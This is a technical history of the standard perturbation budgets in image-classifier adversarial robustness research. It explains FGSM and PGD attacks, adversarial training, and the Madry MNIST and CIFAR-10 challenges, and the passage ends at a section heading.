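# Standard perturbation budgets in adversarial robustness: 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, 4/255 on ImageNet and L2 0.5

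## What a perturbation budget is and where the first values came from

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. With images, the alteration is usually a faint pattern over the whole picture. A person still sees a panda or a handwritten 7, but the network returns some other label, often with high confidence. The perturbation budget, written epsilon or ε, is the limit on how much the attacker may change the input, and it has to be set before anyone can measure how well a classifier withstands such attacks. A robustness figure means little without the budget, since almost any classifier can withstand a small enough change and all of them fail if the attacker may repaint the picture.

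A few budgets have become standard. Researchers mostly use 0.3 on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger set of bigger photographs. Papers now tend to adopt these values by precedent. For example, *SORA* (2026), on a fast form of robust training, uses 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and all but one of its other datasets, "similar to all previous works". The precedent goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which used 0.25 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.007 on ImageNet. All three differ from the values used today, and two are in different units.

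### What the attacker may do

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. An MNIST digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, a CIFAR-10 image 3,072. Call the list x and its length d. The attacker adds a second list δ of the same length. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, write the set of allowed perturbations as

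$$\Delta_p = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^d : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The subscript p specifies the norm used to measure the size of δ. Under the L-infinity norm, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may change all pixel values at once, each by up to ε. Under the L2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes over all pixel values, and the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. The allowed set is a cube around the image under L-infinity and a sphere under L2, and both are called norm balls. Most attacks also keep pixel values within their valid range. For instance, *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks* (2018) searches only the part of the ball where every value stays between 0 and 1, so a pixel already at 0 can only increase.

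The norm and budget make up most of what the literature calls a threat model, which states what the attacker may do and know. Croce and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network completely, the strongest assumption about the attacker's knowledge.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every perturbation in the allowed set. As Croce and colleagues point out, computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard for norm balls even when the network has a single layer, and exact methods do not scale to large networks. Researchers therefore estimate it by running attacks. This gives an upper bound, because an image that survives may still be vulnerable to a stronger attack. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which there is a proof that the classifier's label stays correct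 under every allowed perturbation. It is a lower bound, often well below the true robust accuracy.

The upper bound can be badly wrong. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) singled out a 2015 result in which Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing with only a one-step attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each one by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then tell the images apart, so the true robust accuracy at 0.7 was no better than guessing.

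That argument also sets an upper limit on epsilon, though a high one. The usual requirement, which is stricter, is that every image inside the ball should keep its true label. Croce and colleagues state this requirement and use thresholds from earlier literature for the actual values.

### Epsilon in attacks and in training

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, is the simplest way to spend an L-infinity budget. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights θ does worse on image x with correct label y. The attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, keeps only the sign of the answer, and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

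$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no perturbation in the cube could do more damage. Real networks are only roughly linear, and over a large cube the approximation fails. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α, recomputes the gradient each time, and after each step projects the result back into the allowed set (the projection is the Π below):

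$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its original. Mądry and colleagues start each run from a random point in the ball. On CIFAR-10, their training attack took seven steps of 2 grey levels under a budget of 8, so without clipping, a pixel that kept moving in one direction could exceed the budget.

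Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training does the same with attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem over the data distribution D:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the examples PGD returns. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compare this objective with the standard one, which differs only in having no maximum over Δ. With a budget of zero, that maximum drops out. They also found that, with the full training set, clean accuracy fell as the training adversary grew stronger.

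Epsilon is therefore both a test condition and a training setting that shapes the network itself. Mądry and colleagues used the same value for both, 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues consider it a strength of their benchmark that its threat models match those used in training. A researcher who wants a good score at the standard budget has good reason to train at that budget too, and to accept whatever loss of clean accuracy results.

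### Two pixel scales and the standard values

Image files commonly store each pixel value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 gives values from 0 to 1. Papers state budgets on either scale, and sometimes on both. Mądry and colleagues write 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. Dividing the CIFAR-10 budget by 255 gives 0.0314, about a tenth of the MNIST budget. On the 0 to 255 scale, the MNIST budget is 76.5, which is not a whole number, so an 8-bit file cannot store a perturbation of exactly that size.

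| Dataset | L-infinity budget, 0 to 1 scale | L-infinity budget, 0 to 255 scale | L2 budget, 0 to 1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | no settled value; 1.5 in Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0314 (8/255) | 8 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0314 (8/255) | 8 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 0.0157 (4/255) | 4 | no RobustBench value |

The CIFAR and ImageNet rows give RobustBench's fixed budgets (CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes), and the MNIST L-infinity value is the one used by Mądry and colleagues. The table has no column for the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, because no L1 budget has become standard. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses L1 budgets of 2 and 4 for ordinary CIFAR classifiers and 10 and 20 for ordinary ImageNet ones. Its budgets for robust models range from 2 to 255, depending on the model.

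Even the L-infinity values are less universal than they look in the table. Tsipras and colleagues, two of whom had also co-written the 2017 paper, used 4/255 on CIFAR-10 a year later, with an L2 budget of 0.314. *Tropical Decision Boundaries for Neural Networks Are Robust Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes 0.1 on MNIST and 4/255 on CIFAR-10 as common choices, whereas *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives 8/255 as the common choice for benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), which runs its experiments on MNIST, treats 8/255 as a medium budget and 32/255 (0.125) as an extremely high one, although the customary MNIST value of 0.3 is more than twice that.

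### The three values of 2014

Early work on adversarial examples in deep networks did without a budget. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make a network fail. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, later wrote the problem out like this:

$$\text{minimise } \|x - x'\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that } C(x') = l, \;\; x' \in [0,1]^n$$

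Here C(x') is the label the classifier gives to the altered image x', l is the wrong label the attacker wants, and n is the number of pixel values. The answer is a distance for each image, and the natural summary of a test set is the average distance. Gu and Rigazio still reported this average in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). One small MNIST network had an average distortion of 0.084, and a defence was considered better if it raised that figure.

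Finding the smallest change that causes a misclassification requires a slow optimisation for each image. FGSM replaced this with a single step, but the step's length, epsilon, must be set in advance. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore had to choose values of epsilon, and they reported the error rate at each one.

Their theory explains why a small value could be enough. A linear classifier multiplies the pixel values by weights w and adds up the results. If the attacker sets the perturbation to ε times the sign of each weight, every change raises the total. The total rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values, though no pixel value changes by more than ε. With hundreds or thousands of inputs, changes too small to notice individually add up to a large change in the output, and the more inputs there are, the smaller each change can be.

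The authors gave two reasons why a classifier should ignore changes below a certain size. The first is the limited precision of the sensor. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to a perturbation if every element of it is smaller than that. The ImageNet value of 0.007 is based on this reasoning. According to the authors, it corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet, the Google network under attack, has converted the image to real numbers.

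One grey level on the 0 to 1 scale is 0.0039, though, not 0.007. The network's inputs must have covered a wider range. The paper does not give that range, but one about two units wide would fit, since 2/255 is 0.0078. In present-day notation, the first ImageNet budget was thus about 1/255, a quarter of the current 4/255. Strictly, the argument for this budget applies only to smaller changes, because one grey level is the smallest change that an 8-bit file keeps.

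Sensor precision cannot justify 0.25 on MNIST, which is nearly 64 grey levels, so the authors give a second reason in a footnote. Although MNIST pixels can take intermediate values, each one roughly records ink or no ink. A classifier should therefore handle perturbations of up to 0.25 in either direction, a range of width 0.5, and people can read images perturbed this much without difficulty.

The footnote gives a good reason to allow a large budget on MNIST, but a weaker reason to choose 0.25 in particular. At 0.25, an ink pixel can fall from 1 to 0.75 at most and a blank pixel can rise from 0 to 0.25 at most, so a wide gap remains between them. The gap closes only at 0.5, where every pixel can turn grey, so the same reasoning would also support 0.2 or 0.4. The footnote includes no experiment to support its remark about human readers.

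A lecture at Berkeley two years later suggests how generous the value was. In his slides, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, Goodfellow (2016) showed three perturbations with an L2 norm of 3.96, one of which changed the true class of the image, and added, "This is actually small. We typically use 7!" A change of 0.25 to each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an L2 norm of exactly 7. An attacker with an L2 budget that large could have turned one digit into another, but the digits stayed legible because the change to each pixel was capped.

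The authors gave no reason for choosing 0.1 on CIFAR-10. According to a second footnote, the images had been preprocessed to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation of the processed data. Reading it as a tenth of the pixel range would wrongly give 25.5/255, more than three times the later standard of 8/255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets cannot be compared without undoing the preprocessing.

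*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that, with a perturbation of 0.25 on MNIST, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the attacked test images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A maxout network, which is deeper, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. At 0.1 on the processed CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. The paper gives no error rate for ImageNet, but its one example shows GoogLeNet classifying a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and, after a change of 0.007, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

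For a demonstration of this kind, epsilon only had to be large enough for the attack to work and small enough for the change not to stand out to a reader. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely known collection of attack code, describes the same trade-off, in which larger values make an error more likely but also make the perturbation easier for a person to detect.

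Goodfellow and colleagues also used 0.25 to compare models. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted all twelve. A shallow radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, had an error rate of 55.4%, with an average confidence of 1.2% in its mistakes. Adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and FGSM images, lowered a maxout network's error from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size (plus or minus ε on each pixel) barely helped, leaving the error at 86.2%. Later work also compared defences by listing one error rate for each at a single budget, but the paper's abstract gave more prominence to an improvement on clean images, where the error fell from 0.94% to an average of 0.782% with a larger network.

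The 17.9% error was measured under a single-step attack, and the true error at 0.25 may have been far higher. When Mądry and colleagues repeated FGSM training at large budgets in 2017, their networks learned to handle the narrow set of patterns that FGSM produces but had no robustness against PGD.

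## MNIST: a budget of 0.3 on nearly binary images

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained and attacked their MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3, slightly above the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. Two 2016 papers on attacking undefended classifiers had already used 0.3. Both examined how often an attack worked, and neither argued that 0.3 was the right amount of change for a defence to withstand.

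### From 0.25 to 0.3

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a classifier whose weights they could not see. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them and returned only labels. For their transfer attack, they trained a substitute network on the labels MetaMind returned, computed FGSM perturbations on the substitute, and sent the altered digits to MetaMind. With a perturbation budget of 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the altered digits when the substitute's training started from 150 MNIST test images, and 78.72% when it started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.

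Transfer attacks of this kind needed a large budget. Against a network that the researchers trained themselves, about 22% of the altered digits transferred at 0.25, compared with 85% at 0.5. Even so, the researchers said the MetaMind perturbations did not affect human recognition.

The second paper comes closest to giving a reason for 0.3. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several copies of each type of classifier on different parts of MNIST and measured how well attacks carried over between the copies. They adjusted each attack until the model it targeted misclassified nearly all of 10,000 altered digits, and settled on 0.3 for FGSM. When they compared different types of classifier in their next experiment, they went back to 0.25 so that the average perturbation would be similar in size across attacks.

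This is a sensible way to set epsilon in an attack paper. When a budget chosen this way is used to test defences, an undefended network scores close to zero, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But the budget is unrelated to how much change a person would overlook or what an attacker could plausibly do.

The value also appeared in the documentation of CleverHans, a library of attack code that Papernot and Goodfellow helped write. The 2018 edition of the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* advises researchers on how to report results and gives an example sentence in which a classifier keeps 97.9% accuracy under FGSM "with eps of 0.3". The sentence doesn't specify a dataset or a norm.

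Other researchers had not settled on one number. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2017), published three months after the paper by Mądry and colleagues, uses 0.3 on MNIST for FGSM but 0.2 for an eight-step iterative attack. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) gives 0.1 as a typical value for imperceptible perturbations. In the MNIST appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues trained and attacked their networks at 0.3 without explaining the choice.

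Mądry and colleagues gave no reason either, though they briefly explained their choice of norm. They said the set of allowed perturbations should capture which images look alike to people, and they took the L-infinity ball from earlier work as a natural way to do this. They left fuller measures of perceptual similarity to future research.

### The 2017 experiment

The network was small. It had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by a step that keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 block, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training it classified 99.2% of the clean test digits correctly, and FGSM at 0.3 cut this to 6.4%. For adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues used 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. They then attacked the trained network in several ways, all at 0.3:

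| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 run | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 89.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs, computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

With 20 runs, the attack starts from 20 random points and needs to succeed from only one of them. The robust accuracy reported for this model is usually the 89.3% in the second-to-last row. Gaining this robustness lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. However, robust accuracy kept falling as the attacker used more computation, so a longer attack would probably lower it further.

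Network size also mattered. Mądry and colleagues began with a network with 2 and 4 filters and kept doubling its size. Small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they predicted the same class for every image.

### How a threshold undoes the attack

An accuracy of 89.3% is high for a budget that lets an attacker change every pixel by almost a third of its range. This is largely because most MNIST pixels are either blank (0) or fully inked (1). With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a blank pixel no higher than 0.3 and lower an inked one no lower than 0.7. If the classifier first rounds every value below 0.5 to 0 and every value above 0.5 to 1, both pixels return to their original values.

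In general, the gap between the brightest possible blank pixel and the darkest possible inked one is

$$(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

A perturbation can shrink the gap between black and white pixels from 1 to 0.5 at the old budget of 0.25, to 0.4 at 0.3, and to 0.2 at 0.4. At 0.5 it can close the gap completely, turning every digit into the same grey square.

Pixels with intermediate values are the exception. An attacker can push a pixel across the threshold only if its value lies within ε of 0.5, which at ε = 0.3 means between 0.2 and 0.8. Tramèr and colleagues found that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker can therefore push only about 47 of the 784 pixels across the threshold.

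*Ensemble Adversarial Training* also tested this directly by rounding the inputs to a standard network trained without adversarial examples. An iterative attack with full knowledge of the model produced an error of at most 11.4%. Accuracy was therefore at least 88.6%, within a point of the 89.3% from adversarial training. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which can hinder gradient attacks, so a stronger attack might widen that difference. Even so, the paper treats robustness on MNIST as having a simple "closed-form" solution and warns that defences that succeed there may not carry over to harder data. It identifies no comparably simple clean-up step for ImageNet photographs.

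Adversarial training found a version of this solution without any prompting. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their trained network, they found that only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were doing anything, and that each of the three had a single non-zero weight. An ordinary filter combines a patch of neighbouring pixels, while a filter with one weight only multiplies a pixel by a constant. The network then subtracts another constant and sets negative results to zero, so each filter computes

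$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x - \beta) = \max(0, \alpha x - \beta)$$

The output stays at zero until the pixel value x exceeds β/α. If that threshold is above 0.3, no change to a blank pixel within the budget reaches the rest of the network. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the digit, each with a different brightness threshold. The output layer had also changed. Its biases for the ten digits were strongly uneven, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network had learned to predict them less readily.

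Mądry and colleagues then tried to build these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the network on every test image. This is hard to reconcile with the success of plain rounding. The difference is possibly because rounding removes changes to pixels near both 0 and 1, whereas a filter of the form above protects only blank pixels and still lets through changes to inked pixels between 0.7 and 1.

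Mądry and colleagues also attacked the trained network at other budgets. Accuracy at smaller budgets was at least as high as at 0.3, but it dropped sharply just above 0.3. The drop probably occurs there because the network learned thresholds just high enough to withstand the attacks used in training. The data alone do not explain its position, since a threshold of 0.5 recovers a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1 at any budget below 0.5.

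Training at a larger budget did not remedy this. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) retrained the same network at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0. Robust accuracy, measured at the training budget each time, was 95.53% at 0.1, 92.65% at 0.2 and 91.14% at 0.3. At 0.4, robust accuracy and accuracy on clean digits were both 11.35%. Since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images are 1s, the network had evidently learned to classify every image as a 1, much as the undersized networks had predicted one fixed class at 0.3.

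Sharma and Chen considered this understandable because perturbations that large are plainly visible. But visibility to people does not explain why training fails, and at 0.4 a gap of 0.2 still separates blank pixels from inked ones. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) treats the failure as an optimisation problem. In its experiments the training loss stopped falling at budgets above about 0.35, and it proposes different starting weights for larger budgets. So 0.3 is just below the largest budget at which the standard recipe works on MNIST. Nobody gave this as a reason for choosing 0.3, and Papernot and his colleagues had already used the value in 2016, before Mądry and colleagues published the recipe.

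### The MNIST challenge

In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues publicly challenged other researchers to break their network. An entry consisted of altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images, with every pixel within 0.3 of its original value and between 0 and 1. The organisers published the training code, the architecture and a network trained in the same way, but kept the target network's weights secret, so entrants had to rely on transfer attacks. They also published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone could later confirm that they had not swapped the network.

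The organisers' own transfer attacks reduced accuracy to 96.08%. Within about a week, Florian Tramèr reduced it to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies at once. The best transfer attack came in September. It used AdvGAN, a neural network that generates perturbations, and reduced accuracy to 92.76%.

In October 2017 the organisers released the secret weights, and in November they opened a second leaderboard for attacks with full access to the network. Their starting entry, PGD with 100 steps and 50 random restarts, reduced the network's accuracy to 89.62%. Later entrants used new loss functions, search methods and ways of choosing starting points, which lowered the accuracy to 88.79% in August 2018, 88.06% in early 2019 and 88.00% in August 2021, when Siyuan Yi submitted the last attack to take the lead. The challenge stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

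In almost four years, attackers with complete knowledge of the network lowered its accuracy by a further 1.62 percentage points, or 162 images out of 10,000. The organisers' own PGD attack had lowered it by more than that by using 50 restarts instead of a single run, which left accuracy at 92.52%.

This is good evidence that the original measurement was nearly right for this network, norm and budget. That was unusual at the time. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, noted that after two investigations of published defences, only adversarial training had kept a significant improvement. Defences often fail because they hide useful gradients from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. If that had happened here, an attack that uses no gradients should have done much better than PGD. Francesco Croce's Square Attack, which uses random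 search, reduced accuracy to 88.25% in January 2020, in line with the gradient attacks around it.

The 88.00% is still only an upper bound. The leaderboard's rules also excluded attacks that rotated the digit and attacks at 0.35, although the network was already known to fail soon after 0.3. Rounding the inputs of an ordinary network gives almost the same accuracy under attack, so a high score at 0.3 is weak evidence that a classifier has learned the shapes of digits the way people have.

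### Attacks outside the budget

Sharma and Chen objected mainly to the 0.3 limit itself, which they called an unrealistic constraint on the attacker. They dropped it and used an elastic-net attack (EAD), which searches for a perturbation that causes a misclassification while keeping a mixture of the L1 and squared L2 norms small. An L1 penalty tends to produce large changes to a few pixels rather than small changes to many. They computed the perturbations on three undefended networks and tested them on the adversarially trained one, using 1,000 test digits. They also ran PGD at larger budgets and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which is EAD without the L1 penalty. A confidence setting controls how confidently the undefended networks must misclassify the digit, and raising it helps the attack transfer but makes the perturbation larger.

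| Untargeted transfer attack | Success rate | Average L1 | Average L2 | Average L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at a budget of 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.27 | 0.80 |
| Carlini-Wagner, confidence 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.70 | 0.76 |
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.64 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.19 | 0.97 |

EAD at confidence 30 fools the network on almost as many digits as PGD at 0.8, with about an eighth of the L1 distortion and a third of the L2 distortion. The average EAD perturbation also has about half the L2 norm of the largest change the challenge allows. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L1 norm of 235 and an L2 norm of 8.4. Sharma and Chen observed that PGD leaves visible noise over the whole picture even at 0.3, where it mostly failed to transfer.

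These attacks exceed the 0.3 limit the network was trained under. A change of 0.97 turns a blank pixel into an inked one, and no threshold can undo that. Sharma and Chen also judged visual distortion from sample images and norms, so their evidence that the EAD digits look better to people is informal. Nor does an L2 norm of about 4 guarantee that the true label survives, as an example in Goodfellow's 2016 lecture had shown. But anyone who dismisses the attacks for exceeding the limit concedes Sharma and Chen's main point. The L-infinity ball was meant to stand for perceptual similarity, and on MNIST it includes heavy noise over the whole image while excluding a few stray dots.

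Tramèr and colleagues made a similar point while staying closer to the original rules. They rotated each digit by 20 degrees before running an iterative attack at 0.3. With rotation alone, error stayed below 5%, but adding the attack reduced the accuracy of both the adversarially trained network and the network with rounded inputs to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels in each image, both networks fell below 50%. This shared failure suggests that the two networks owed their robustness to the same thing. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that training on rotated digits and digits with flipped pixels would presumably help, but they left open whether anyone could list every kind of change that ought to count.

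Galloway and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from such results: the adversarially trained MNIST network does worse than an equivalent undefended network under slightly extended threat models. They listed rotations, flipped pixels and the addition of the same constant to every pixel among its weaknesses. They saw the case for a single norm, since the field had few standards for assessing robustness and an L-infinity budget lets researchers compare defences by one number. But they worried that this convenience "rewards overfitting a particular threat model".

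Galloway and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simple classifier, a logistic regression that separates 3s from 7s. Goodfellow and colleagues had reported an error of 99% for it under FGSM at 0.25. Galloway and colleagues reduced this to 59% by adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and starting the weights at the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. The error on clean digits rose from 1.6% to 4%. An extreme penalty reduced the error under attack to 25%. They did not present this as a success, because a model's score at one epsilon is a poor guide to its behavior at others. They recommended attacking models with steadily larger perturbations until accuracy falls below chance, and comparing how quickly it declines.

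The same experiment casts doubt on the claim that people can easily read digits at these budgets. Galloway and colleagues altered 3s and 7s by at most 0.25 per pixel and judged some of them ambiguous even to people, with a faint 3 visible in what had been a 7. If so, 0.3 does not reliably meet the usual requirement that every image in the ball keep its true label. That requirement concerns what a person sees, so it is not enough that the original digit can be recovered by rounding, which restores most of its pixels.

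Mądry and colleagues also reported, from PGD attacks, that their MNIST network kept "quite good accuracy" under L2 perturbations as large as 4.5, though it was trained only at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They thought perturbations of that size could confuse even a person. Sharma and Chen's results suggest that the reported accuracy was a serious overestimate. EAD fooled the network on 94.5% of digits without access to its weights, using perturbations with an average L2 norm of 4.19. Some of those perturbations must have exceeded 4.5, but an attacker with access to the weights should be able to do at least as well.

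The learned thresholds are a likely explanation. While a blank pixel stays below the lowest threshold, the first layer outputs zero for it and its gradient is also zero, so PGD gets no signal that a larger change would have an effect. This barely weakens the attack under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, since a blank pixel cannot cross a threshold above 0.3 anyway. An L2 budget of 4.5 is large enough to turn 20 blank pixels fully into ink, but PGD has no gradient to follow toward that change.

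Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, argued that the dataset was far from solved, because no existing network met the standard of being fooled only by large changes that make sense to a person, such as making a 4 look more like a 9. Their own model learns a separate distribution of images for each digit and classifies a new image by how well each distribution accounts for it, a method known as analysis by synthesis. They tested it in the L-infinity, L2 and L0 norms, the last of which counts the changed pixels. The attacks included gradient-based ones, ones that use only the model's outputs, and one designed against this model. They reported state-of-the-art robustness in all three norms and found that most of the successful adversarial examples had moved visibly towards the boundary between two digits.

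The older test is still in use. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) evaluates a small MNIST network against FGSM and PGD at seven values of epsilon, up to 0.30. Its PGD attack takes 20 steps of 0.01, so unless it starts from a random point, it can change a pixel by at most 0.2, even when the budget is 0.30.

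## CIFAR-10: a budget of 8/255

Rounding protects MNIST digits because most of their pixels are already black or white. Colour photographs have pixel values across the whole range, so rounding would destroy the picture along with the attack. Mądry and colleagues used a much smaller budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, allowing each colour value to change by at most 8 out of 255, and their best network still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images.

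### Where the 8 came from

Mądry and colleagues state the budget alongside the number and size of the attack steps, but they don't give a reason for it or cite an earlier CIFAR-10 paper that used it. Goodfellow and colleagues had used 0.1 on preprocessed images, which is an unlikely source for 8. But 8 was already in use on ImageNet, where Alexey Kurakin and colleagues at Google tested it in 2016 as one of several budgets on the 0 to 255 scale. Mądry and colleagues discuss earlier adversarial training on ImageNet, so they may have taken the value from that work, but they don't say so.

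### Training and attacking at 8

They used a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, in its ordinary size and with layers ten times as wide. They trained each size separately on clean, FGSM and PGD images, then tested all six networks at a budget of 8.

| Training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
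| Clean | wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | ordinary | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | ordinary | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training did not protect the networks against PGD, although they classified FGSM images even more accurately than clean ones. PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under PGD to 45.8% and lowered its clean accuracy by 7.9 points. On MNIST, training for robustness to a budget almost ten times as large lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points.

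During training, PGD took seven steps of 2 grey levels, or 14 levels in total. The lowest and highest values allowed for a pixel are 16 levels apart, so PGD could cross most of the ball and recover from a bad starting point. Accuracy under this seven-step attack was 50.0%. For their hardest test, Mądry and colleagues took 20 steps of the same size, which reduced accuracy to 45.8%, and they found no other settings that lowered it significantly further. Accuracy was 46.8% under a 30-step attack using a loss function from Carlini and Wagner, which directly compares the scores of the right and wrong classes.

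Transfer attacks reduced accuracy much less. The robust network had 64.2% accuracy against PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained copy of it, and 86.0% against those computed on a copy trained only on clean images, barely below its accuracy on unaltered images.

The wide network's average loss on attacked training images fell to 0.0218, compared with 1.11 for the ordinary one. A loss that close to zero means that the network classified nearly all of those images correctly, yet it failed on more than half of the attacked test images. It was therefore large enough to fit the training data at a budget of 8, which suggests that the remaining errors arose because much of its robustness did not carry over to new images.

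Mądry and colleagues also attacked the network at budgets up to about 30. Accuracy declined gradually as the budget grew, unlike on MNIST, where their network's accuracy fell sharply just above its training budget. They thought the result at 8 was significant but far from satisfactory, and expected larger networks to improve on it.

At 8/255, an ordinary network gets almost nothing right and the best network of 2017 got a little under half, so the benchmark could be used to separate useless defences from good ones and still had room to show improvement. On MNIST, the leading network was already at 89%. The extra room on CIFAR-10 probably helped to keep 8/255 in use, whatever the reason for first choosing it.

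### The CIFAR-10 challenge

In July 2017, a month after the MNIST challenge opened, the same team started one for CIFAR-10. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) again made the code public and kept the weights secret, but entrants could now change each of a pixel's three colour values independently by at most 8.0 on the 0 to 255 scale.

The organisers' best transfer attack left the secret network with 63.39% accuracy. They extended the deadline by a month, to mid-October, but the leaderboard for transfer attacks lists no better result, and all four of its entries are theirs. On MNIST, an outsider took the lead within about a week.

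On 10 December 2017 they released the weights and opened a leaderboard for attacks with full access to the network. Their starting entry, 20-step PGD, reduced accuracy to 47.04%, a little above the figure for the network in the paper. In August 2018 Tianhang Zheng submitted two stronger attacks. Running the same 20-step PGD from ten random starting points reduced accuracy to 45.21%, and the Distributionally Adversarial Attack reduced it to 44.71%. The attacks had therefore lowered accuracy by 2.33 points in eight months, and running PGD from more starting points accounted for 1.83 of them.

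The organisers hoped that researchers who proposed defences would run similar challenges, so that others could reproduce and compare their results. They had also released the weights of a robust network for anyone to use as a baseline. The network had been trained with a budget of 8/255, so anyone who wanted a fair comparison with it had reason to test at 8/255 too.

### Nine defences from one conference

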